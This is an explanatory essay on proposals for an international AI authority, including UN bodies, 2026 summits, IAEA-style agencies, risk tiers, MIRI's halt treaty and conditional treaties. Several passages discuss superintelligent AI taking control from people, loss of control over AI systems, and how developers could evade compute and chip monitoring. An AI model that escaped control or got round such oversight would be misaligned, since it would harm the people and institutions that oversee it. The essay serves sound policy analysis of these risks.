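# How an International AI Authority Could Protect Safety Without Stifling Innovation and Competition

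## What an international AI authority would do, and where it could overreach

An international AI authority is a proposed body that states would create to set AI safety rules and to check or enforce compliance across borders. No such body with binding powers existed in early December 2026. That year's proposals mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and companies build it into many products. An application is a particular use of AI, such as filtering spam or ranking job applicants, not the model behind it.

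The argument for an international authority is that a model trained in one country can reach users and attackers in all the others. In June 2026, a United Nations scientific panel warned that AI systems could do catastrophic damage, either because people misused them or because the systems went wrong on their own, according to *From AI to 'killer robots'*, a page from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe. States would give the authority a safety mandate, meaning a legal task and powers to prevent serious harm from AI. If the mandate were too broad, the authority could slow useful research and shield large firms from rivals. It could also delay harmless products and make their developers spend money and staff time on compliance. How likely these problems are depends on which powers states give the authority and which AI systems those powers cover.

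### The powers such a body might hold

The authority's lightest power would be setting standards. It would write down how to test a model, for example for how much it would help someone build a biological weapon, and what result counts as a pass. A standard becomes binding only when a government puts it into law or a customer includes it in a contract.

Inspection, which diplomats usually call verification, goes further. The authority's staff, or evaluators it approves, would get access to a model and its records to check the developer's account of them. Certification adds a formal finding that the model meets the standard. A developer without a certificate might still be allowed to sell the model, though cautious customers would go elsewhere. Under licensing, the developer may not train or release the model until the authority gives permission. Finally, restriction is an order to pause,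 limit or withdraw a system, including one already in use.

An international body would have no police of its own, so it would need member states to enforce even its binding orders. One way they could do so is by restricting access to their markets. At a November summit in Barbados, French President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept agreed safety principles before selling in a market, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley wanted more direct control. She agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said this should be a condition of the sale.

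Each of these powers can overreach. Firms that can spare engineers for committee work may quietly write their own methods into the standards, which is one route to regulatory capture, where firms steer their regulator to their own advantage. Inspectors see trade secrets, and perhaps the model's parameters, so a leak from the inspectorate would itself be a safety failure. Licensing creates queues, and a six-month wait that only annoys a large company could put a start-up out of business. A mistaken restriction on a model affects every hospital or school that has built something on it. Restriction also works badly on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because the authority can't control the copies people already have. This gives the authority a reason to step in before release, when it knows least about how people will use the model.

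A rule can also overreach by becoming outdated. If every member state must ratify each amendment, a limit that made sense for one generation of models may still apply to a later one, where it is no longer justified. Some treaties avoid this through tacit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect unless enough states object by a deadline.

### What the United Nations already has

Two UN bodies deal with AI worldwide, and neither holds any of these powers. The General Assembly set them up in August 2025, after several years of preparation. An advisory body's 2024 recommendations had included a standards exchange and a small AI office at the United Nations.

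The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members from all five UN regions and a three-year remit, provides evidence on AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the co-chairs made no policy recommendations in their first report because they thought this would politicise the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for discussion, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It meets again in New York in May 2027, after which its present mandate runs out.

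Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, counted delegations from 163 countries in Geneva. UN Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI, allAfrica reported. This attendance gives the Dialogue some claim to speak for the world, but the Dialogue cannot make developers do anything. Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that member states could review the two mandates, and perhaps strengthen them, only in 2027 or 2028. However, any state may put a resolution to the General Assembly before then.

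China has been building a separate institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in July to establish it, with Shanghai as its tentative seat, according to Tanner and colleagues. Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, which is a different role from safety inspection.

### The political position in late 2026

At the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The week's most specific proposal was a one-page statement, which the office of the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). By then, leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the President of the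 European Commission had signed it. The number of countries had risen to 21 when the Dutch government released the statement on 22 September.

The signatories made three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by qualified outsiders who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and see that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
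3. UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The third request is modest next to the list of possible powers. It covers standards and some form of inspection, but not licensing or restriction, and a model that crosses a threshold would trigger only a meeting. The leaders also did not settle who would make the testing in their first request mandatory. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya were among the first signatories, but the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were not. The United States and China hold roughly 75% and 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to the UN panel's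 figures. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker his own agreement during Britain's G20 presidency.

France, which chaired the UN Security Council that month, convened a high-level meeting on AI the next day, 23 September. Four guests from outside government spoke, and Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes their requests. Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can be aligned, monitored and kept safe. A licensing body would impose a similar condition, but Altman did not say who would judge the evidence. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as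 a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, together with verification systems and common tests. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, saw the main danger in an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else, and asked for more disclosure and more open-source AI.

The governments disagreed more. The French foreign minister called for rules made within the UN and a global governance mechanism, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the same meeting. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, which rejects global governance of AI, said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. Russia's representative wanted each state to decide its own controls.

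Some of the absentees signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) on 9 November. Its signatories were nine heads of state or government, including those of France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing non-sensitive results in a standard format. But they left oversight with "competent national authorities", and the developers promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

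Guterres went further on 23 November, at the close of the Barbados summit. He asked member states to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common testing approaches, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he told the Security Council the next day that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned public trust because governments held their makers to account. Regulators in those industries have powers such as issuing licences and grounding aircraft. Guterres did not say whether his overseer should have equivalent powers, and he leaves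 office at the end of December.

### Two errors, and the tools for avoiding them

A regulator can err by letting a dangerous system through or by burdening a harmless one. Raising the pass mark on a given test stops more dangerous models but also fails more safe ones, and only a better test reduces both errors. A disaster has victims and leads to an inquiry, while hardly anyone notices when a small firm abandons a product because of the paperwork. An authority that answers mainly for disasters will therefore lean towards strictness, while one that depends on the goodwill of industry will lean towards leniency.

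Proportionality is the principle that a rule should burden people no more than its aim requires and its benefit justifies. These are separate tests, because a rule's benefit can justify its burden even when a lighter rule would achieve the same aim. Under the precautionary principle, serious possible harm can justify controls before anyone has proved the harm. A regulator can apply both principles, which people often treat as opposed, by acting early on weak evidence and choosing the lightest measure that would work.

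No authority could assess every AI system separately, so it would have to sort them. A risk tier is a legal class of AI systems that have the same duties because they are judged to pose similar risks. The EU's AI Act uses risk tiers. A threshold is a measurable line, such as a level of revenue, tested ability or computing power, above which extra duties apply. The usual measure of computing power is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer used to train the model, which laws use as a rough indicator of what the model can do. Tiers and thresholds save effort but are less accurate than separate assessments, because they will always misclassify some systems.

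### A worked test

A simple way to ask whether a rule's benefit justifies its burden is to compare the harm it should avert with what it costs. The rule is worth having when

*p* × *H* × *s* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of the harm, *H* its size, *s* the share of it that the rule prevents and *C* the rule's cost. Suppose the rule is a yearly evaluation by outside experts, and apply it to one spam filter and one frontier model. All the numbers are invented.

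| | Spam filter | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of serious harm in a year | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Size of the harm | $200,000 | $100 billion |
| Share the rule prevents | one half | one fifth |
| Expected harm averted | $1,000 | $20 million |
| Cost of the rule | $50,000 | $8 million |
| Break-even probability | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,500 |

For the spam filter, the rule costs fifty times what it saves. That ratio stays the same however many spam filters there are. With ten thousand of them, society would spend $500 million a year to avert $10 million of harm. For the frontier model, the rule saves two and a half times its cost, even though the harm is less likely and the evaluation catches less of it.

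The rule can pass this test and still be disproportionate. A lighter rule might require the developer to run prescribed tests itself and report incidents. If that cost $2 million and prevented 15% of the harm, it would avert $15 million in harm and leave a net gain of $13 million, compared with $12 million for the full evaluation. The full evaluation's extra protection is worth $5 million but costs an extra $6 million. If the outside evaluation also delayed the release by a month, and that month were worth $40 million to the developer and its customers, the total cost would rise to $48 million and the rule would fail the test.

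The last row of the table, the probability at which cost and benefit are equal (*C* divided by *H* × *s*), shows where the method is dependable. The probability estimate for the spam filter could be wrong by a factor of forty without changing the answer. For the frontier model, someone who puts the probability at 1 in 10,000 should reject the rule, while someone who puts it at 1 in 100 should accept it even at ten times the cost. Informed people differ by that much, and experience does little to settle the disagreement. If developers have released 300 frontier models without a catastrophe, we can rule out only probabilities above about 1 in 100 per release at the usual 95% confidence (roughly 3 divided by the number of releases). Ruling out probabilities above 1 in 2,500 would take about 7,500 releases without a catastrophe, and even then the calculation assumes that the next model resembles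 the earlier ones, although a frontier model is by definition more capable than most of them.

When an AI system could cause grave harm, it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, according to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the UN panel's report. Waiting for better evidence is the normal response to ignorance, and it works well for lower-stakes systems such as spam filters. The formula does not capture this difference, because it gives the same expected loss for a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $100 billion and a certain loss of $100 million. A government can absorb a $100 million loss and correct its policy the following year. If the $100 billion loss involves mass death or a lasting loss of control over AI systems, correction may be impossible, whereas states can always relax a rule that turns out to be too strict.

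That reasoning supports some precaution, but it needs a limit. If *H* is large enough, any probability above zero will justify any restriction, and even the spam filter will need a licence if someone can imagine how it might lead to disaster. Strict rules can also do harm that relaxing them later cannot undo. If a rule delays a model that would help to find a treatment, for example, patients may die in the meantime.

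## The case for a strong authority limited to the most capable models

The treaty could limit the authority's safety mandate to the most capable models, so that it doesn't cover products like the spam filter. Supporters think that catastrophic risk comes from a few models, which only a few companies can afford to build. An authority could inspect those companies closely, and restrict them if necessary, while having no power over anyone else. Those companies are also the ones best able to pay. At its hypothetical price of $8 million, the outside evaluation in the worked test would add 0.8% to the cost of a $1 billion training run, but it would exceed the entire budget of many start-ups.

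### OpenAI's 2023 proposal

OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever set out this position in the company's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). By superintelligence they meant future AI far more capable than systems that match people's general ability. They thought AI might outperform experts in most fields within ten years, and that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for the most advanced projects. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, writes safeguards for nuclear material, inspects nuclear sites and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

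Any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power, would answer to the authority. The authority could inspect systems, require audits and test whether developers met safety standards. It could also limit how widely they deployed a model and set the level of security it needed. Below the threshold, companies and open-source projects could build models without licences or audits. The three founders thought the systems of 2023 posed risks similar to those of other internet technologies, which societies already had ways of handling. They also wanted the authority to leave national matters, such as what an AI may say, to individual states.

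They drew the line mainly because they thought similar standards for much weaker technology would "water down the focus" on the dangerous systems. Suppose an authority has 200 inspectors. If it oversees ten developers, it can assign 20 inspectors to each. If it also oversees 2,000 smaller developers, each inspector has about ten companies to cover, and most of the work is on models that could not cause a catastrophe. This is a good argument against applying the same standards to everyone, but smaller developers could still have light duties, such as reporting serious incidents.

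Judit Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* leaves privacy, bias and market regulation out of the organisation's mandate, because governments with very different values can agree that they don't want a catastrophe but can't agree about those subjects. The organisation would keep a register of the interfaces through which customers' software uses high-risk models, and would revoke access for those who broke its principles. Bayer accepts that developers could get around this with unregistered interfaces or private systems.

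OpenAI has consistently wanted to spare smaller developers. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) asked for minimal extra burdens on most developers, open-source models and almost all uses of existing technology. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wanted American frontier rules to cover only a "handful of well-resourced laboratories". However, OpenAI's idea of which systems are harmless has moved with the technology. Its 2023 proposal exempted the models of that year, and its 2025 statement mostly exempted models that were much more capable.

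OpenAI has been less consistent about how strong the authority should be. In June 2026 it called for an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. In September it proposed global standards that national governments would decide whether to adopt and that "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*). A month later Altman told staff that he leaned towards a body like the IAEA, with inspections above a capability threshold, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. He also said that OpenAI must not fall behind its rivals while waiting for everyone to agree.

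Under the 2023 proposal, companies would begin voluntarily and national governments would follow. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are now working on a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Huxiu reported that in October the companies were still arguing over whether the body should test models itself or leave testing to others.

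### Belfield's International AI Agency

Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, worked out how governments could build such an agency from institutions that already existed. He wrote the paper in September 2024 and described five phases:

1. National AI safety institutes test the next generation of frontier models. Belfield expected this to happen during 2025 and to give governments evidence of how dangerous the models were.
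2. The institutes share data and test models together. When they agree on the best way to run a test, and their governments adopt it, they have a common standard.
3. Governments use the regular AI summits to align their domestic rules and to agree on the levels of risk that call for extra safeguards. A permanent secretariat could follow up between summits.
4. Monitoring begins. At first this means comparing what companies publish with the regulations and with independent findings. Later the agency tries out remote cryptographic checks, which can reveal an undeclared training run without revealing what the chips are computing.
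5. Auditors visit the largest data centres. To protect trade secrets, they might check only a random sample of chips for signs of tampering.

Even at the end of this process, the agency would mainly set standards and inspect. Belfield thinks that approval for individual training runs may become necessary, but he leaves it to national regulators. The agency's strength would come from a separate treaty, under which states would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. These chips quickly become outdated, so a country could not stockpile enough to stay at the frontier. Belfield and his co-authors estimated that the controlled chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and about 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so the controls would not affect ordinary computing.

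Belfield gives the agency two tasks, taken from the IAEA's statute. It would develop and monitor safeguards, and it would also promote research and share the benefits of frontier AI, for example by helping countries acquire skills and computing infrastructure. Sharing the benefits would give countries without frontier developers a reason to join. Altman made a similar offer in July 2026, when he proposed a US-led forum that would make the technology available to countries and companies that followed its rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The second task might also correct an authority's tendency towards strictness, because an agency that has promised to spread AI will hear complaints about delay. But it might also lead the agency to go easy on the developers whose models it wants to share.

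### How the compute threshold spares smaller developers

Belfield would prefer to regulate models by what they can do, but developers often discover this only after training or even after release. They know roughly how much computing power a training run will use before it starts, so he uses training compute as a proxy, with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the figure he gives for OpenAI's GPT-4. A company planning a larger run would have to notify its government, and might later have to submit a risk assessment or wait for approval. A smaller run would go ahead without notice, so the rules would not slow low-risk work. The exemption is only partial, because Belfield's diagram of the system shows models of both sizes being tested before release.

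He expected the threshold to affect only five to ten companies, each doing at most one or two frontier runs a year. The largest runs would soon cost billions of dollars, which no academic group, open-source project or start-up could raise. Compliance would be a small part of that cost. By 2030, he thought, a run could reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and need 5 gigawatts of electricity, which would be hard to hide. That is 2,000 times the 2024 threshold, so he wanted the threshold to rise over time to keep covering only a few systems.

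This case assumes that capability keeps following training compute. Belfield acknowledged that his proposals would be much less compelling if that relationship weakened, if developers found much more efficient algorithms, or if they learned to spread a large training run across many sites. An authority that relied on a compute threshold would therefore need a way to replace it.

### The comparison with the IAEA

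*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of an "IAEA for AI" point out that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules. They add that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, that AI changes faster than institutions can respond, and that private companies play a much larger part in it. Governments also lack the kind of shared view of the danger that followed the bombing of Hiroshima.

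Belfield had already answered some of these criticisms. He argued that test results would help settle the disagreement about risk, that most assessments consider the IAEA a success, and that although a trained model may be intangible, inspectors can find the enormous data centre needed to train it. This last argument is persuasive for training but much less so once a model has been trained, because someone who has a copy of a dangerous model doesn't need to train another. As Hatz notes, Sastry and colleagues, a group that included Belfield, acknowledged that the release of a trained model's parameters has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

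Belfield also has no good answer to the concern that an AI agency would develop too slowly. He presents the IAEA's slow growth as encouraging because its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, yet it later won wide acceptance for intrusive inspections. But the IAEA's model inspection agreement came thirteen years after its founding. At that pace, an AI agency founded in 2027 would reach the same stage in 2040.

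Membership is another weakness. Belfield thought the agency would probably include the United States and its allies but not China. If the danger comes from a few developers and some are Chinese, such an agency would be strict with only some of them. Threatening to withhold chips might not persuade China to join. According to one study in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The study concludes that rivals won't see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

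### The four tiers of the Framework Convention

Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, wrote their proposal for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Instead of a single line between regulated and unregulated models, they suggest four tiers based on a model's risk to global public safety:

| Tier | Assessed risk | International rule |
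|---|---|---|
| One | Negligible | No coordinated restrictions. States may regulate or not, though common liability rules may apply |
| Two | Manageable | Licences under common global standards, which national bodies could administer |
| Three | Tolerable | Only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system |
| Four | Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until adequate safeguards exist |

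A political council would decide how much risk to accept, much as nuclear regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage to stay below 1 in 10,000 per year. A scientific commission would estimate the risk each type of model posed, and an agency would write the licensing standards and monitor compliance. If AI control techniques improved quickly, most systems would belong in tier one and the joint laboratory would have little to do. If capabilities advanced much faster than control techniques, many of the most advanced systems would move into tiers three and four.

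This design is stricter at the top than Belfield's, because tier three would end commercial competition over the models it covered. It may also cover more than it first appears to. Tier two requires everyone involved in the "development or use" of a system to hold a licence. Read literally, that includes a hospital that uses a licensed model. Where scientists disagree about the risk, Cass-Beggs and colleagues want decisions to follow the most conservative reasonable estimate. Suppose tier one ended at a risk of 1 in 10,000. A model that most experts put at 1 in 100,000 would still need a licence if one credible group put it at 1 in 1,000. Cass-Beggs and colleagues say methods for measuring such risks are at an early stage, so disagreements of this size would probably be common.

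### Expansion, and dangers below the line

The main objection to a narrow mandate is that it might expand, and that it would miss serious dangers if it didn't. Some proposals include plans for expansion. Bayer expects the organisation she proposes to add branches for ethics, human rights or data governance once it is established. The CIGI paper suggests further agreements on manipulation, concentrations of power and military AI.

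Supporters reply that states would have to consent to each extension. Under the CIGI proposal, states would negotiate and sign each agreement separately, so a government that accepted safety licensing would not have to accept rules on manipulation. But the CIGI council could still make the safety agreement stricter by amending it and moving the boundaries between the tiers. An ordinary model might then need a licence without any new treaty.

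Dangerous models below the computing threshold are the more difficult problem. A specialised model for designing biological molecules may need far less computing power than a frontier model and still help someone make a weapon. Bayer lists narrow AI among the risks that her scheme doesn't cover, and Belfield expected the safety institutes to start testing biological design tools. General-purpose models also take less computing power to build as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a dangerous ability that first appeared at 10²⁶ FLOP would need only about 10²⁵ FLOP two years later, and many more developers could afford to build a model with it.

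Belfield's rising threshold would keep the number of regulated companies small, but it would stop covering some models that might be as dangerous as when the rules first applied to them. The CIGI tiers would keep those models under control while the commission considered them dangerous, but the number of licensed developers would grow. Once a dangerous ability becomes cheap to develop, an authority cannot cover it and still regulate only a few large companies.

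Supporters can answer that national governments remain free to regulate whatever the authority leaves out, and that controlling the most capable models gives defenders time to prepare. Lehane, who accepts that open models will increasingly approach today's frontier, cites Greg Brockman's idea of a "defenders window", a limited period when the best models can help strengthen critical systems before attackers have similar tools. The argument about time is reasonable for cyberattacks, because defenders can use the period to find and fix software flaws. It is weaker for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes much longer to produce and distribute than a software patch. If no defence were ready in time, the authority would have to control who could obtain the computing power. The CIGI paper accepts this in its fast scenario, in which the licensing system must keep anyone outside it from getting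 the means to build a dangerous model.

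## The case for putting precaution first

Belfield's agency would let companies build ever more capable models as long as they met its standards. Some researchers doubt that anyone can write adequate standards for superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, argue that neither regulators nor developers know how to align it with human values. They want governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. They accept that a halt would sacrifice useful AI capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

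### Irreversible harm, late warnings and racing

Scher and colleagues agree that a ban is usually a poor way to handle a dangerous technology. They make an exception for AI because humanity could probably survive the cyberattacks, biological weapons, wars and economic upheaval it might cause, but not a superintelligent system that took control from people. Such a takeover would be irreversible, whereas governments could lift a halt that proved unnecessary.

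Scher and colleagues put the probability of human extinction at about 10%, a figure they take from collections of expert opinion. In a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents gave less, and nobody can check any of these numbers. But the argument doesn't depend on 10% being right, because governments already demand strict precautions, for example in the nuclear industry, against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

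Waiting for clearer evidence is risky because developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it, not just the few companies that could have trained it. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues think that if AI systems took over AI research, they might produce far more capable successors within months or a few years. A safe limit would therefore have to be well below the level at which anyone expects danger.

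Competition makes it harder for a company to act on these worries. A company may believe that if it stopped, its rivals would build superintelligence anyway, so it would lose its place in the market and do little for safety. Some companies paused parts of their work in 2026, but competition limits how long a company can pause. Countries have the same problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. They conclude that a halt must be global, and that the United States and China must each be able to check that the other is complying.

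### The MIRI draft agreement

The full text of *An International Agreement* (2025) includes a draft treaty with fifteen articles. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would make decisions by consensus. Below it, a technical body would run inspections and update the limits, though either country could veto its decisions. The limits on training compute are:

| Training run | Rule |
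|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer submits its code and data in advance, uses only approved techniques, and needs written permission from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban would start at a hundredth of Belfield's threshold. Under Belfield's proposal, a company that crossed the threshold would at first only have to notify its government. The ban would also have ruled out some models already available in 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. MIRI chose a low limit to leave a margin for better training methods.

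Software is hard to track, so the agreement would mainly control hardware. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters and register the location, type and number of their chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴, so the owner of a small undeclared cluster could evade monitoring but would find a banned run impractical. The 120-day deadline looks optimistic, because MIRI's timetable allows about two years to find clusters with 16 to 100 chips.

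Inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use would help show what the chips in a declared facility were doing. The technical body could also slow the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If the body still couldn't rule out prohibited work, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

Compute limits alone would not stay effective for long, because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls by about two-thirds a year. The agreement would therefore restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose models, ways to spread training across many sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. The technical body would monitor some of this research and prohibit the rest. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the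 prohibited research. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

MIRI says people could keep using existing AI. Companies could run their old models in monitored data centres, and the agreement encourages research on applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. The technical body could also approve training above 10²⁴ FLOP for purposes it considered safe, including medical technology and self-driving cars. But these exemptions depend on its director-general, and either the United States or China could block them.

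Permission to run old models also depends on when the agreement begins. In August 2025, MIRI judged that running existing models would do little to help anyone create superintelligence. Models have become far more capable since then, and MIRI expects supervision to become harder, or even impossible, the longer governments wait.

Enforcement could itself cause a disaster. Members would start with measures such as sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb a data centre, even in a non-member country, if they had credible evidence of work on superintelligence there. MIRI argues that frightened governments might do this anyway, and that written conditions and a review by the Council would make misuse less likely. This argument is plausible for a small country with one suspicious facility, but an attack on a nuclear-armed state could start a war that did irreversible harm.

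MIRI does not expect governments to adopt all this at once. Its *Summary* (2026) describes earlier stages in which the United States and China would track their own chips and then tell each other in advance about major training runs.

### The conditional treaty

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, proposed a treaty that would let frontier development continue unless evaluators found a reason to stop it. It would work as follows:

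1. National AI safety institutes set a compute threshold and revise it as methods improve.
2. Above the threshold, the institutes or other public bodies test each model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings. They can also ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk stays below a set level.
3. Accredited private auditors check the developer's security, risk management and safety culture.
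4. If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the state where it is being developed makes the developer pause.

Cloud companies would also check who their customers were and report how much computing power they used.

This treaty would cost much less than MIRI's if most frontier models are safe, because developers could finish and sell them. But it relies on evaluations that Scholefield and colleagues themselves describe as immature. Small changes in how testers word a question can alter the result, and testers can't anticipate every way a model might cause harm. The UK's institute has said that its tests can't certify a system as safe. Tests can also raise false alarms, since a model that answers biology questions well may still be of little use to an amateur trying to make a weapon.

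The proposal is unclear about what should happen when test results are inconclusive. In one sentence, the institutes "should be convinced" that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. In the next, states order a pause if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institutes. Because the tests are so unreliable, many results would be inconclusive, so the choice between these rules could matter more than the threshold. With the burden on developers, the treaty might stop nearly as many frontier models as MIRI's would, while with the burden on the institutes it would stop only those whose dangers the tests revealed.

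### Who would bear the burden

| | MIRI draft | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|
| User of an existing chatbot | Keeps the chatbot, but may wait decades for a much better one | Keeps the chatbot, and may wait longer for the next one if the institutes order a pause |
| University laboratory | Must declare a cluster larger than 16 H100s and give up prohibited research | Has no audits below the threshold, but its cloud provider reports its use |
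| Start-up adapting an open-weight model | Needs permission above 10²² FLOP and must stop at 10²³ | Depends on how the institutes count training compute |
| Frontier company | Stops training frontier models and accepts monitoring of its data centres | Pays for audits and continues unless the institutes order a pause |

According to MIRI, a well-funded university laboratory has about sixteen H100s. A laboratory could keep two eight-chip servers on campus, but a third would put it over the limit. It would then probably have to move its chips to a larger facility, although it would still own them and could use them remotely. The research restrictions are the heavier burden because they apply to experiments of any size. A doctoral student who found a much more efficient way to train language models might be breaking the law even if the experiments ran on one chip.

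Scholefield and colleagues don't give a figure for their threshold, so it is uncertain how the conditional treaty would treat the laboratory. The proposals they reviewed set thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. At 10²¹, 16 H100s would exceed the threshold in about 18 hours and many academic projects would need an audit, while at 10²⁵ hardly any would.

Most start-ups that adapt existing models would stay within MIRI's limits. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. A start-up could therefore train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 24 billion tokens before reaching 10²² FLOP. Adapting the model to 100 million tokens of company documents would use less than 0.5% of that allowance. The conditional treaty might be harder on this start-up if the institutes also counted the compute used to train the original model, because even a small change could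 then require an audit. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about what to count.

The MIRI draft would end a frontier company's main line of research, but it would also protect the company's existing products from new competitors. Owners could keep selling access to the about 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, while a newcomer would need a special exemption to train a model with even a tenth as much compute. The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training, so the newcomer would have little chance of catching up.

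### The cost of lost benefits

About 150,000 people die every day, and sufficiently advanced technology might prevent nearly all of those deaths, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author nevertheless wants AI development to slow down. Amodei wrote in August 2026 that curing most human disease would be possible in about five to ten years, as quoted in *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease*. If he is right, a halt lasting decades could lead to hundreds of millions of preventable deaths.

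In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". The condition is ageing and disease, which will kill nearly everyone now alive if medicine does not improve. His models count only the interests of people who already exist, and on that basis he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In the forum version, he cautions that he left out other important considerations, including the aim of minimising extinction risk for its own sake.

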